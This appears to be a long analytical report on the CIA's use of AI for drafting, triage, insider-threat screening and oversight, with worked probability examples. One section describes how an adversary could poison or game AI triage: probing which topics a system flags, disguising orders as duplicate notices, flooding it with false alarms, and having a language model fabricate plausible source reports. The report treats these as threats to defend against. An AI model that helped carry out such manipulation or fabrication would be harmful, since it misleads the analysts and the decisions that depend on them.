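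A model can also be too conventional. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* warns that AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretations, although the standards encourage dissent. If the analyst asks for five alternatives, she may get five versions of the same mainstream view. It would help to write down her own alternatives first, as with her own estimate.

### What the CIA learned from war games

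Analysts can get less conventional suggestions by having the model play a character. Snow Globe, software from In-Q-Tel, uses language models to play war games in which players may try anything they can describe. In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit investor that works closely with the CIA. Andrea Brennan and colleagues, who include CIA staff, described Snow Globe in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence, in December 2025.

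In April 2025 six people used Snow Globe to work out a response to an invented geopolitical crisis. Each chose an AI assistant with a particular character, such as the "Aggressor", which preferred the most aggressive course of action, or the "Pacifist", which preferred the least aggressive. Players gave the experience an average of 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. That was apparently three of only four people who answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. All who answered agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but accuracy is hard to judge in a partly fictional world. These results are a reason to run larger trials, but they do not show that the suggestions were good.

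In an earlier trial, the team used a small model, Mistral 7B, whose answers often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when that didn't suit the assigned character. A larger model did this less. The same fault could easily mislead an analyst. If she asked her AI co-worker to make the best case that C will close the strait, and its answer leaned towards compromise, she would get a weak argument and might conclude that her own view was sound.

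Only one player, who had much more experience writing prompts than the others, explicitly asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning. A platform should therefore show sources by default. Long answers put players off even when the content was valuable, so a checker that lists 40 possible faults may be less useful than one that lists only the worst three.

Brennan and colleagues see a model's tendency to make things up as an advantage in a game, where the software has to invent believable events. The CIA would need to keep those events out of the index its co-workers search, or an invented naval order could turn up as evidence in a real assessment. Snow Globe can also play a game many times without people, but the results would only show how the model tends to play. If C closed the strait in 70 games out of 100, an analyst couldn't infer from this what C intends to do.

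### Whether the standards need to change

Most of the standards' current text dates from January 2015. The director of national intelligence approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's page *IC Analytic Standards*. McMahon points out that Directive 203 does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. He wants ODNI to revise it to make clear that the human analyst remains responsible for an assessment, whatever tools she used.

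*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by SCSP and the Australian research institute ASPI, also called for new tradecraft standards. The Cipher Brief's opinion article proposes that the standards cover the data that went into an AI tool, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a particular model. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, goes further in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, arguing for a new way of thinking about the whole craft and warning that the agencies could otherwise become obsolete.

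The reply is that the existing standards matter more now. They describe a good assessment, and most apply regardless of who or what drafted it. A made-up source breaks standard 1 whether a person or a model invented it. The Cipher Brief's article calls for revision but also makes this argument. It argues that policymakers can now get analysis from many commercial services, so rigorous methods are what set the intelligence agencies apart.

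Most of the proposals would add to the standards without replacing any, so ODNI could accept both arguments. It may not need a tenth standard, because Standard 1 already requires analysts to describe the methods behind their judgments, and ODNI could issue guidance that these methods include the use of AI. The guidance would have to be short, because every new requirement adds to the list analysts have to check.

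McMahon proposes that AI tools follow principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including one that an explanation must correctly reflect how the system produced its output. A language model's stated reasons may not describe how it reached its answer, so if ODNI enforced that principle strictly, the CIA could hardly use such models for analysis. ODNI could instead require the platform's log of each exchange with the model and a record of what the analyst changed afterwards. A reviewer can check both without trusting the model's explanation.

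## Sorting information and looking for spies

An analyst can check a draft only against the reports she knows about. The CIA collects far more than its analysts can read, so the material has to be sorted first. Defense One reported that the AI co-workers would help sort it.

Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's former digital chief, wrote in a paper for the Aspen Institute (2024) that the agency was already using AI for "content triage, translation, and transcription". She gave Osiris, a platform for publicly available information, as the most vivid example. Her account makes it more believable that software was already scanning data streams by April 2026, as Legal Tech Monitor reported, but it doesn't show that AI agents were doing the scanning.

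### How triage works

Suppose 10,000 items that might concern country C and its strait arrive in one day. They include broadcasts, intercepted calls, newspaper articles and reports from human sources. Software first transcribes the speech and translates everything into English. A mistake here affects every later step. If C's naval officers call the strait "the gate", a literal translation may read like a conversation about a building, and the software will rank it low. The platform therefore has to keep the original so a linguist can go back to it.

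Next, the software removes duplicates. It can compare the items' embeddings, as in retrieval, and treat very similar ones as copies. Three hundred newspaper copies of the same agency story then take up one line on the analyst's screen. Grouping near-copies is safer than deleting them, because a small difference can matter. An analyst who saw the two reports of C's naval orders side by side might also notice that they came from the same man.

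A model then scores every remaining item for how likely it is to matter. Developers can train it on items that analysts used or ignored in the past, or give a language model a written description of what the analyst needs. A model trained on past choices will repeat earlier analysts' blind spots. It may also fail when events take a new turn, since the first messages of a war may not resemble anything in ten years of peacetime traffic. GovCIO's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, which describes the NSA's research on sorting documents, warns that an algorithm behaves unpredictably on data unlike its training data.

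Finally, the software compares each score with a threshold. Items that score above it go to the analyst, preferably with the original text and a description of the source. The rest stay in the database, where she will find them only if she searches.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is an unimportant item that the software passes to the analyst, and a miss is an important item that falls below the threshold. With a given model, the agency can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. In this invented example, 50 of the day's 10,000 items are important, and the analyst needs two minutes to read each item she receives.

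| Threshold | Items passed on | Items that matter among them | False alarms | Misses | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 2 hours |
| Middle | 240 | 42 | 198 | 8 | 8 hours |
| Lenient | 1,250 | 49 | 1,201 | 1 | 42 hours |

Two retired CIA executives told the April summit that AI turns a flood of data into a manageable stream, according to SCSP. The agency can easily make that stream as small as it likes by raising the threshold. The strict setting leaves the analyst with less to read, but it loses 20 of the 50 items.

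The right setting depends on what each kind of error costs. If a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, the software should pass on an item whenever its probability *p* of mattering satisfies:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the agency would spend five hours reading to avoid one miss. Then *F* is 2 minutes, *M* is 300 minutes, and any item with more than about a 0.7 per cent chance of mattering is worth passing to an analyst. Moving from the middle to the lenient setting adds 1,010 items, of which seven, also about 0.7 per cent, matter, so the change is barely worth it. For a warning of war, *M* would be much larger and the lenient setting clearly better, but the agency would need five or six analysts to do the reading.

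This rule works only if the scores are real probabilities. About one in ten of the items the model scores at 10 per cent should turn out to matter. A language model will produce such scores on request, but the agency has to check them against the outcomes.

Misses are also hard to count because nobody reads the rejected items. To estimate them, people can read a random sample of those items. At the middle setting, the software rejects 9,760 items, including eight that matter. An analyst who reads 500 of them has about a two-in-three chance of finding none of the eight, and might wrongly conclude that the software misses nothing. The agency would have to combine samples from many days, or insert old items it knows are important and count how many the software rejects.

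### The NSA's plans

The NSA has the same problem on a larger scale, since it takes in signals from radar and weapons systems every day as well as foreign communications. David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, said on 8 September 2026 that it was looking at how to use AI so that "we could triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He expected analysts to use AI soon to evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks. The article does not estimate how much valuable information the software would miss.

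The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output to make sure the agency is complying with the law, ExecutiveGov reported. GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* adds that he wants AI to help analysts, not replace them. His checks would catch an item the agency had no right to use, but not an important call that the software ranked too low, because the person checking would never see it.

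### Where the claim about spies came from

Cointelegraph, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, reported that the CIA's new tools would also help detect spies. Neither Politico's account, available in Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), nor Defense One's attributes this to Ellis, and SCSP's summary of the summit doesn't mention catching spies. SCSP's online recording of the event would show whether Ellis said it, but the page has no transcript, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

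The claim about looking for spies may be a misreading. Politico's headline, as reproduced by OODA Loop, was "CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies", and Semafor also wrote about analysing information that human spies had gathered. A hurried writer could turn that into analysing information to find spies. SCSP's page also quotes a speaker who said AI helps "to find people with the motivation, aptitude, and access to help you". That means finding people to recruit, but it could also be confused with catching spies.

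Even so, software that looks for spies is realistic. Intelligence agencies have long watched their own employees for signs of betrayal, and the NSA uses AI to monitor its analysts as they work, according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil-liberties group.

### Ten spies among 100,000 people

Imagine a test that catches 99 per cent of spies and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent people. An agency uses it on 100,000 people, ten of whom are spies. It will flag about ten spies and 1,000 innocent people. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged person is a spy is:

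P(spy | flagged) = (0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990) ≈ 1%

Although the test is 99 per cent accurate, about 99 of every 100 people it flags are innocent, because spies are so rare that the 1 per cent of innocent people it wrongly flags far outnumber all the spies. Psychologists use the term "base-rate neglect" for the mistake of ignoring this rarity and assuming that a flagged person is 99 per cent likely to be guilty.

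A second test helps a lot if it is independent, meaning that innocent people who fail the first are no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. If the second test is equally good and the agency gives it to everyone the first one flagged, nearly ten spies and about ten innocent people will fail both, so about half of those flagged twice will be spies.

But real tests are seldom independent. If the first looks for unusual working hours and the second for unusual logins, an officer who is up with a newborn and works at three in the morning may fail both. Suppose half of the innocent people who failed the first test also fail the second. About 500 of them remain, and a person who has failed both tests still has only a 2 per cent chance of being a spy. A check of bank records would add more information, because innocent reasons for working odd hours are unlikely to also cause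 unexplained deposits.

Screening works even better when it starts with a smaller group. Suppose a secret document was leaked by one of the 100 people who had read it. The original test will, on average, flag the leaker and one innocent person. Screening software is therefore much more useful to investigators who already have a lead than to an agency that wants to search its whole workforce.

A false alarm can harm an innocent officer. She may lose access to her compartments, and so be unable to do her job, while investigators go through her finances and travel. She may not be allowed to see the evidence, and her colleagues will notice her absence. The suspicion can last for years. In the 1990s the FBI was looking for a spy working for Russia and wrongly suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, who had to leave his work for well over a year. The spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent. No software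 was involved in that case, but a score from a machine could make such a suspicion look more objective than it is.

False alarms harm the agency too. If each of the 1,000 takes 40 hours to resolve, they will occupy 20 investigators for a year. An investigator who has cleared 100 people in a row may give less attention to the next one, who could be the spy.

### Tests on invented employees

Agencies and companies rarely publish records of their employees' behaviour, so researchers mostly test insider-threat software on artificial data. The standard dataset, CERT, simulates an organisation's emails, web use, logins and file access. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports one result of 96.61 per cent accuracy on CERT, but accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. With ten spies among 100,000 people, software that never flagged anyone would be 99.99 per cent accurate.

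A better measure is F₁, which combines true positives (*TP*), false positives (*FP*) and false negatives (*FN*), and ignores the innocent people whom the software correctly leaves alone:

F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Existing methods average 0.99 on the CERT simulation but only 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulation with 15 kinds of insider attack. Changing the simulation lowered the score considerably, and moving to a real agency could easily lower it more.

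Flynt built another simulated company to test language models. Ordinary software determined what happened on each of 51 days, and a language model wrote only the text of the messages, so the records couldn't contradict each other. Of the 2,904 records, 106 related to one of three insiders. Jordan carelessly put a password in code. Tasha was disgruntled and looked at other departments' files. Jax was malicious. He copied files on one night, compressed them on the next and moved them out on a third, while keeping his messages deliberately bland. A program that examined each day separately would miss the connection between these steps.

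Ten language models first picked out suspicious activity and then gave verdicts. Eight of them had the same F₁ of 0.80 on the first step, but on the verdicts some of these eight scored a perfect 1.0 and others 0.80. If the benchmark counts people, a model that finds two of the three insiders and accuses nobody else gets 0.80, so missing one person could explain the whole difference. False alarms on ordinary days varied far more, differing about a hundredfold between models with equally good verdicts. At an agency, that could mean 1,000 innocent suspects instead of ten.

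In one scenario, an attacker phones an employee, tricks him and then logs in under his name. The stronger models cleared the employee, while the weaker ones noticed the attack but misclassified him. In a real agency, that mistake could send investigators after the wrong person while the attacker continued.

The benchmark also shows a drawback of demanding more evidence. Requiring two separate signals before anyone investigates reduces false suspicion, as in the example of the 100,000 people, but it would always miss insiders who leave only one, such as the careless Jordan. It could also miss a real spy who photographs documents he is allowed to read and otherwise leaves the computer system alone.

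*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write artificial computer logs in which 1 per cent of messages pointed to an insider threat, then compared Claude with GPT-4o at finding those messages. Claude did better on nearly every measure, especially false alarms. But Claude had also written the logs, so it may have done better because they contained the patterns it associates with threats. The 1 per cent rate is also generous. At that rate, half of all alarms from the 99 per cent accurate test in the earlier example would be correct, compared with one in 100 when there is one spy among 10,000 people.

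Investigators also need to know why the software flagged someone. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) tested such explanations with small language models on CERT data. For one detector, an explanation supported by the first run held up in only one of three repeat runs. A stated reason that changes when developers retrain the software is weak grounds for investigating someone. The models tested had at most eight billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

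Tests on artificial data can rule out bad tools, since software that can't find Jax is unlikely to find a trained spy. Good results are less reliable evidence that a tool will work on real people, because the simulated insiders do only what their designers thought of, and the simulated innocent employees behave less oddly than real ones, who get divorced, fall ill and work late. Real records, meanwhile, label every uncaught spy as innocent, so software trained on them will learn to find the kind of spy who gets caught.

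### Checking the CIA's own sources

Counterintelligence officers also have to decide whether a foreigner who offers secrets is genuine. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal by a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, suggests that an AI system could handle the first contact with "walk-ins", people who turn up and volunteer information. Some of the agency's best sources were walk-ins, but most walk-ins are disturbed, have made up their information or are "dangles" sent by a hostile service. Mulligan also cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers by their faces with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse in the field.

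The base rate is much higher here than in a search for ten spies. Suppose ten of every 100 walk-ins are genuine, and the system is right 98 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would pass about ten genuine people and two others, so roughly 85 per cent of those it passed would be genuine. It would also turn away one genuine volunteer in 50, who might have been the most important source of the decade. And it could pass a disturbed man who believes his own story, because he isn't lying. It makes more sense to use such a system to decide how carefully to meet someone than whether to meet him at all.

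Foreign services face the reverse problem when they use AI to watch CIA officers. Mulligan gives the example of an officer who hides a memory card for a source in a paper cup and drops the cup in the street. Scores of people in every city drop cups each day, and no camera system can identify the one that matters. A security service can't investigate them all, but it can investigate every cup that a suspected intelligence officer drops. As before, it helps to start with a small group, so Mulligan concludes that officers' cover will become more important.

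### Planted information

The simulated staff in these tests didn't know how the software worked, but a foreign intelligence service would try to find out. It could give a double agent ten stories to tell his CIA contact, note which subjects prompt follow-up questions, and later build false reports around those subjects. Unlike hidden instructions in a document, this works even if the model does exactly what its developers intended, because the false report would matter if it were true.

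Curveball deceived the agencies before the Iraq war without AI, but AI makes fabricated reports easier to write. According to Mulligan, a source who has lost his access, or never had any, can give a language model his colleagues' names, his ministry's structure and his own past reports, and have it write plausible new ones. He could run the model on his own computer to avoid discovery. The new reports would agree with everything he had said before, which a triage system may well treat as a sign of reliability.

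An adversary can also try to make real information look unimportant. Country C could send its order to the minelayers in the format of the daily harbour notice, changing only two lines. Software that removes duplicates might then discard the order as a copy of yesterday's notice. Or C could produce so many convincing false alarms that the CIA raises its threshold for alerts to save its analysts' time, and then give the real order.

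According to SCSP, speakers at the April summit warned that automation bias could lead people to trust confidently worded but poisoned output. They recommended protecting data as critical infrastructure and using small models trained on vetted data to detect manipulation. Such a model can catch tricks that resemble known ones, but having people read a random sample of rejected items is a better defence against new tricks, because an adversary can't predict which items will be read. The CIA can also keep its scoring rules secret and change them from time to time, though it has to retest them after each change.

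### Why human sources may become more valuable

The Cipher Brief's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World* disputes the columnist David Ignatius's prediction that human spies in the field "will become rare". Mulligan first argues that as AI makes satellite images and other technical intelligence cheap for everyone, they give no country much of an advantage, just as betting models stopped giving gamblers an edge at the racetrack once all serious gamblers had them. Intelligence that rivals can't easily get remains valuable, such as a leader's intentions or the contents of a computer with no network connection.

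He also expects electronic communication to become less trustworthy, since AI can imitate voices and may help break encryption. Officers would then rely more on old methods such as brief meetings and hidden packages.

The main difficulty for Mulligan's argument is that AI also makes human sources harder to recruit and meet. Cameras and face recognition can reveal a meeting weeks later, and Mulligan accepts that the margin for error is shrinking. His argument still holds, because human sources can become more valuable as they become scarcer, but this also supports Ignatius's prediction. The CIA could end up with fewer but more important spies, and lose a larger share of its human reporting whenever a foreign service caught one.

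His argument about disinformation bears most directly on triage. He imagines a country that produces ten fake telephone calls for every real one of intelligence value, all impossible to tell apart by listening. An intercepted call then has a one-in-11 chance of being real, and no scoring model can improve on that from the content. A human source in the right office might know which calls took place, even if he didn't know what the callers said. If he is right nine times out of ten about both real and fake calls, his word that a particular call happened raises the probability from 9 per cent to 47 per cent:

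(1 / 10) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 0.9, and 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 47%

He is the independent second test that is hard to find in an agency's own computer records. To use him this way, the triage software would have to consider who provided a report and how often that source had been right, as well as what the report says. For the most sensitive sources, that track record is likely to be in a compartment that neither the analyst nor her AI co-worker may open.

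## Keeping the decisions with people

Ellis said the CIA would ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions", no matter how much sorting, drafting and checking the AI co-workers do, according to the Politico article that Simple News Channel reposted. Lakshmi Raman, the agency's chief AI officer, similarly said that AI can speed up processing, but people take on the risk, decide the intent and make the decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*.

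Neither official's reported remarks define a "key decision". Approving a finished assessment must be one, and so must choosing between "unlikely" and "likely". Picking the 20 reports a model receives is less obviously one, although that choice can determine which of the two words the analyst approves. The promise could therefore cover most of the analyst's work or only the final approval.

### What happens when nobody acts

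People can approve each output before it takes effect, supervise a system that acts unless they stop it, or review its work afterwards. If the person is busy or asleep, an output that needs approval has no effect until they return, while under the other two arrangements the system acts without them.

Suppose an AI co-worker detects at three in the morning that country C's minelayers have left port, and drafts a warning. If an analyst has to approve it, the warning waits until she reads it and may arrive too late. If she only supervises, the warning goes out after, say, 15 minutes unless she stops it, so a false alarm reaches the White House if she isn't watching. If the agency relies on later review, the warning goes out at once, and someone checks a sample of the month's warnings. That review may improve future warnings, but it can't undo a decision made because of a false one.

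Specialists call a person who approves each output "in the loop" and a supervisor "on the loop". SCSP reported that Wayne McCool, the former CIA manager, argued at the April summit for keeping people in the loop. Legal Tech Monitor expects officers to move to being on the loop as they take charge of teams of agents. That is likely, because approving every choice would take too long. If an officer had ten agents that each made 50 choices a day, approving all 500 at two minutes each would take nearly 17 hours.

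The CIA could require a person's approval where a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to reverse, such as making a key judgment or granting access to a compartment. Supervision is enough when the AI sends a report to the right desk, and later review is enough when it groups duplicates. Urgent warnings remain difficult because delay and error are both harmful. The agency could send them immediately with a clear notice that no person has checked them.

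Approval can also become a formality. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a human in the loop only "ceremonially". The CIA could guard against this by recording how often reviewers change or reject drafts. Since a reviewer who approves every draft may have received only good ones or may have stopped reading, the CIA could also plant a few errors to see who notices.

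### Choices that come before approval

Choices made before a supervisor sees a draft limit what she can decide. If an analyst asks the AI co-worker whether C is preparing to close the strait, the answer will focus on minelayers and naval orders. If the analyst asks what C wants from its neighbours, the answer will focus on sanctions and the foreign minister's interview. Both questions are reasonable, but they lead to papers with different opening sentences.

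The software then selects which reports to retrieve. Suppose the platform holds 200 relevant reports, of which 60 suggest that the strait will stay open and 140 suggest that it will close. A search for text that resembles "closing the strait" may favour the 140, because a report can suggest that the strait will stay open, for example by describing tanker bookings, without mentioning a closure. If the model receives 20 reports and only two suggest that the strait will stay open, the evidence appears to favour closure by nine to one, although the ratio in the full collection is closer to two to one. A supervisor who checks those 20 reports may not notice the imbalance, because every statement in them could be true.

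The co-worker's list of alternatives also limits how often the analyst can be right. If the list includes the true explanation 80 per cent of the time, and she picks it 90 per cent of the time when it is there, she will be right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases. Choosing more carefully could raise that to 80 per cent at most. To do better, someone has to think of explanations that are not on the list.

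The finished paper usually omits these choices. The Cipher Brief's article on replacing the intelligence cycle says that the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed "do not travel with the document". It proposes that AI tools record each step so that the agency can search and audit the reasoning later. But a complete record could take longer to read than the paper took to write. Supervisors would get more use from a few lines above the draft that give the question, how many reports were found and how many were left out, and the alternatives the analyst rejected.

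### Pfaff's argument that AI is a co-author

Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at the National Intelligence University, centred her argument on these early choices in the June 2026 issue of Studies in Intelligence, the CIA's journal. She writes that earlier technologies mostly changed what analysts had to work with, such as the amount of data and the speed of processing, while people still did the deliberating. Generative AI helps form the thought by suggesting how to frame a problem and which options to consider, so she calls it a co-author of analytic reasoning.

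She draws on Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking happens across people, tools and documents rather than inside one head. Human colleagues also influence how an analyst frames a problem, but an AI system can do so at every stage, for every analyst, with the same tendencies each time. The analyst then judges the system's proposals, and may accept them uncritically under time pressure. The supervisor has to judge a text without knowing how much of the reasoning was the analyst's own.

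Pfaff makes five recommendations:

1. Agencies should separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts that produced them.
2. They should require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques.
3. They should use several AI models together with human judgment, so that analysts don't all converge on the same answer.
4. They should teach analysts about fabrication, bias and overconfidence in AI output.
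5. They should keep logs, add validation steps and investigate when AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

Her article is a short research note with no experiment. As evidence that AI cannot think, she notes that language models, when asked, respond that they can't generate new knowledge. This is poor evidence either way, because a model's description of itself reflects its training. But her main argument doesn't depend on whether AI can think, since an AI system's suggestion about framing can influence a paper in either case.

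The recommendation to separate the AI's contributions from the analyst's is the hardest to carry out. An analyst can mark a paragraph that the AI wrote, but she can't easily mark an idea she got from the AI and wrote up herself days later. Training is easier and less controversial. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) also calls for training and argues that analysts need basic AI literacy but not the computing and statistics needed to build the tools. Investigating mistakes may matter most in the long run, because it could show whether the other four measures work.

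### The case for delegation

The same issue of the journal carries a more favourable account by Kenneth Malphurs, a member of the CIA's Senior Analytic Service. He gave an advanced AI model a 1960 article about computers by Joseph Becker, an early specialist in information technology. He asked the model to compare Becker's concerns with today's, rewrite the article with "AI" in place of "computer", and then help him draft an essay about the results. Malphurs says he managed the process by testing arguments, rejecting wording that felt wrong and trying more versions than he would have written alone. He says this left him more energy for what he wanted to say.

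He also reports that the model generalised where he needed specifics, made everything sound more complete than it was, and tended to sound authoritative rather than express uncertainty. He concludes that AI is strongest at preparing and comparing material, weakest at deciding what matters, and useful only under supervision. The tendency to sound authoritative is especially serious in intelligence work, where an analyst may have to tell the president that she has low confidence in her own judgment.

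Malphurs had Becker's article in front of him and could spot a misreading. An analyst would find that harder if her AI co-worker had summarised 200 reports she hadn't read. Malphurs's account also partly supports Pfaff. He writes that the argument is his own, but also that the model's first comparison "produced the core insights" of the essay. Although he chose the experiment and rewrote the text, the model influenced the ideas at the stage Pfaff worries about.

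A broader argument for delegation starts with Martin, the pseudonymous counterintelligence analyst, who sees intelligence itself as a form of delegation. If a policymaker can rely on an analyst without repeating her work, an analyst could perhaps rely on software. But the policymaker can trust the analyst because she has a record, a supervisor and a career to lose, and can answer questions in person. The CIA would have to supply something comparable for an AI co-worker, such as a scored record of its past judgments and a named person who answers for each paper.

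Officials also promise that AI will free time for harder thinking. That will depend on managers, who could give analysts more time for each paper or demand more papers. Malphurs expects some jobs to move from writing towards "review, correction, or orchestration", but correcting drafts doesn't necessarily involve deeper thought. He also warns that tools can spread through a workforce much faster than an institution learns to use them. Becker expected the changeover to computers to take five to seven years, while Ellis allowed a couple of years for the co-workers.

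### Whether people notice wrong advice

The plan relies on analysts to reject bad suggestions, and experiments show that people often fail to. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation that was said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger who had done the same task in a 2022 survey of nine countries.

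In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Judging by the number of trials, these percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was correct, about half the total, so people probably followed wrong advice about twice as often as the percentages imply.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when they heard that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they heard it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). It hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an AI. This suggests that the CIA should show analysts an AI co-worker's measured error rate for the task at hand.

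Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they can't prove it. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, about what they would get by guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the cadets may have resisted wrong recommendations mainly because they could identify the aircraft themselves.

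But expertise gives only partial protection. In an earlier experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with 40 AI suggestions, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). The radiologists' task was closer to an analyst's work than the aircraft test was, because it required professional judgments from ambiguous evidence.

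Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has found nothing wrong in 200 drafts has little reason to read the next one closely. People can also wrongly reject a system's correct output. According to the same paper, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

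AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated that answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Rewards for accuracy made them seek less advice and answer more accurately, but they still rarely said they didn't know. This is worrying for the CIA because "we do not know" is sometimes the most accurate thing an analyst can tell a policymaker.

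Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, since everyone in the aircraft test answered first and some still switched to the wrong answer. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking them is easier than doing the task alone. An AI co-worker's explanation should therefore link each claim to a sentence in a report, so that the analyst can check it in seconds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The CIA can change the interface and accountability without waiting for a better model.

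### Whether people and AI do better together

The largest recent comparison supports giving analysts AI, but it doesn't support the common assumption that a person plus AI beats either alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) combined 1,955 results that compared people using AI with people working without it. It measured the difference with *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

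g ≈ (mean with AI − mean without AI) / standard deviation

The average effect size (*g*) for people with AI compared with people alone was 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people working alone. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working by itself, the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

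The effects behind these averages differ widely between tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that a 2024 review of 106 experiments, by some of the same researchers, found losses in tasks where people made decisions and gains where they created content. The combination outperformed both people and AI when people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On this evidence, analysts can more safely use an AI co-worker to draft a paragraph than to choose a probability.

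People may do worse in such experiments partly because they never learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from the 2024 review. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people received explanations and then found out whether they had been right. With explanations but no such feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. CIA analysts may wait months to learn an outcome, and sometimes never do, so they get little of the feedback that seems to help.

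If models become better than analysts at estimating probabilities, human approval could make assessments less accurate. The CIA might still want a person to decide, since someone has to answer to policymakers and an analyst may know things the model doesn't. But the agency should know how much accuracy it loses this way, if any. It could find out by scoring the AI's estimates, the analysts' own estimates and the published ones. If the published estimates did worse than the AI's over several hundred judgments, the analysts' changes would be reducing accuracy on average.

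### Loss of skill

Evidence on lasting loss of skill is more indirect. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on people who use language models for office tasks, in which fluent help gave them a strong sense of understanding but the least learning. That work is about what people learn from a task, so it doesn't show whether an experienced analyst would forget how to do it.

Junior analysts are probably at greater risk than senior ones. Pfaff warns that AI could reduce the exchanges with mentors through which they learn to think analytically. Today's reviewers learned to spot a missing report by writing papers from raw reports and having editors criticize them in detail. Some of the people reviewing AI drafts in 2036 will have joined after the co-workers arrived. If they have rarely built an argument from the evidence themselves, they will find it harder to notice what a polished draft leaves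 out.

The CIA could have new analysts write their first papers without an AI co-worker, and have all other analysts write a few papers each year the same way. This would use up some of the time the software saves. But if the quality of these unaided papers declined steadily, the agency could detect a loss of skill that the AI's help would otherwise hide.

### More drafts for the same reviewers

In the following hypothetical case, the number of drafts grows faster than the time to review them. Analysts produce 100 drafts, ten of which contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors. With *N* drafts, an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*, the number of errors that remain is:

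N × e × (1 − c) = 100 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 2

AI co-workers then help the same analysts produce 500 drafts with the same error rate. The reviewers are more rushed and catch only 60 per cent:

500 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 20

Output has grown fivefold and the number of published errors tenfold. If the reviewers have 200 hours, they could spend two hours on each of the 100 drafts but only 24 minutes on each of the 500, so they would plausibly catch a smaller share of the errors. To get back to two published errors, they would have to catch 96 per cent, or the co-workers would have to cut the error rate from 10 to 1 per cent.

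A second, independent reviewer who also catches 60 per cent would reduce the 20 errors to eight. The second review will catch fewer if both reviewers rely on the same AI summary of the evidence.

The agency could instead keep publishing 100 papers and give the saved time to reviewers. If they then caught 90 per cent of the errors, one error would remain instead of two. That would make the case for delegation much stronger, but managers would have to resist publishing more. The CIA has released none of the figures needed to do this calculation for its own papers.

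### Officers in charge of agents

The review problem grows when AI systems act as well as write, as they would under Ellis's ten-year forecast of officers managing teams of agents. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), published in the CIA's journal four months before his speech, is the fullest public sketch of such an arrangement and describes a change in three phases. Rachel Grunspan, a retired CIA officer, directed the agency's Digital Futures office, where her two co-authors work. The article gives their views, not official policy.

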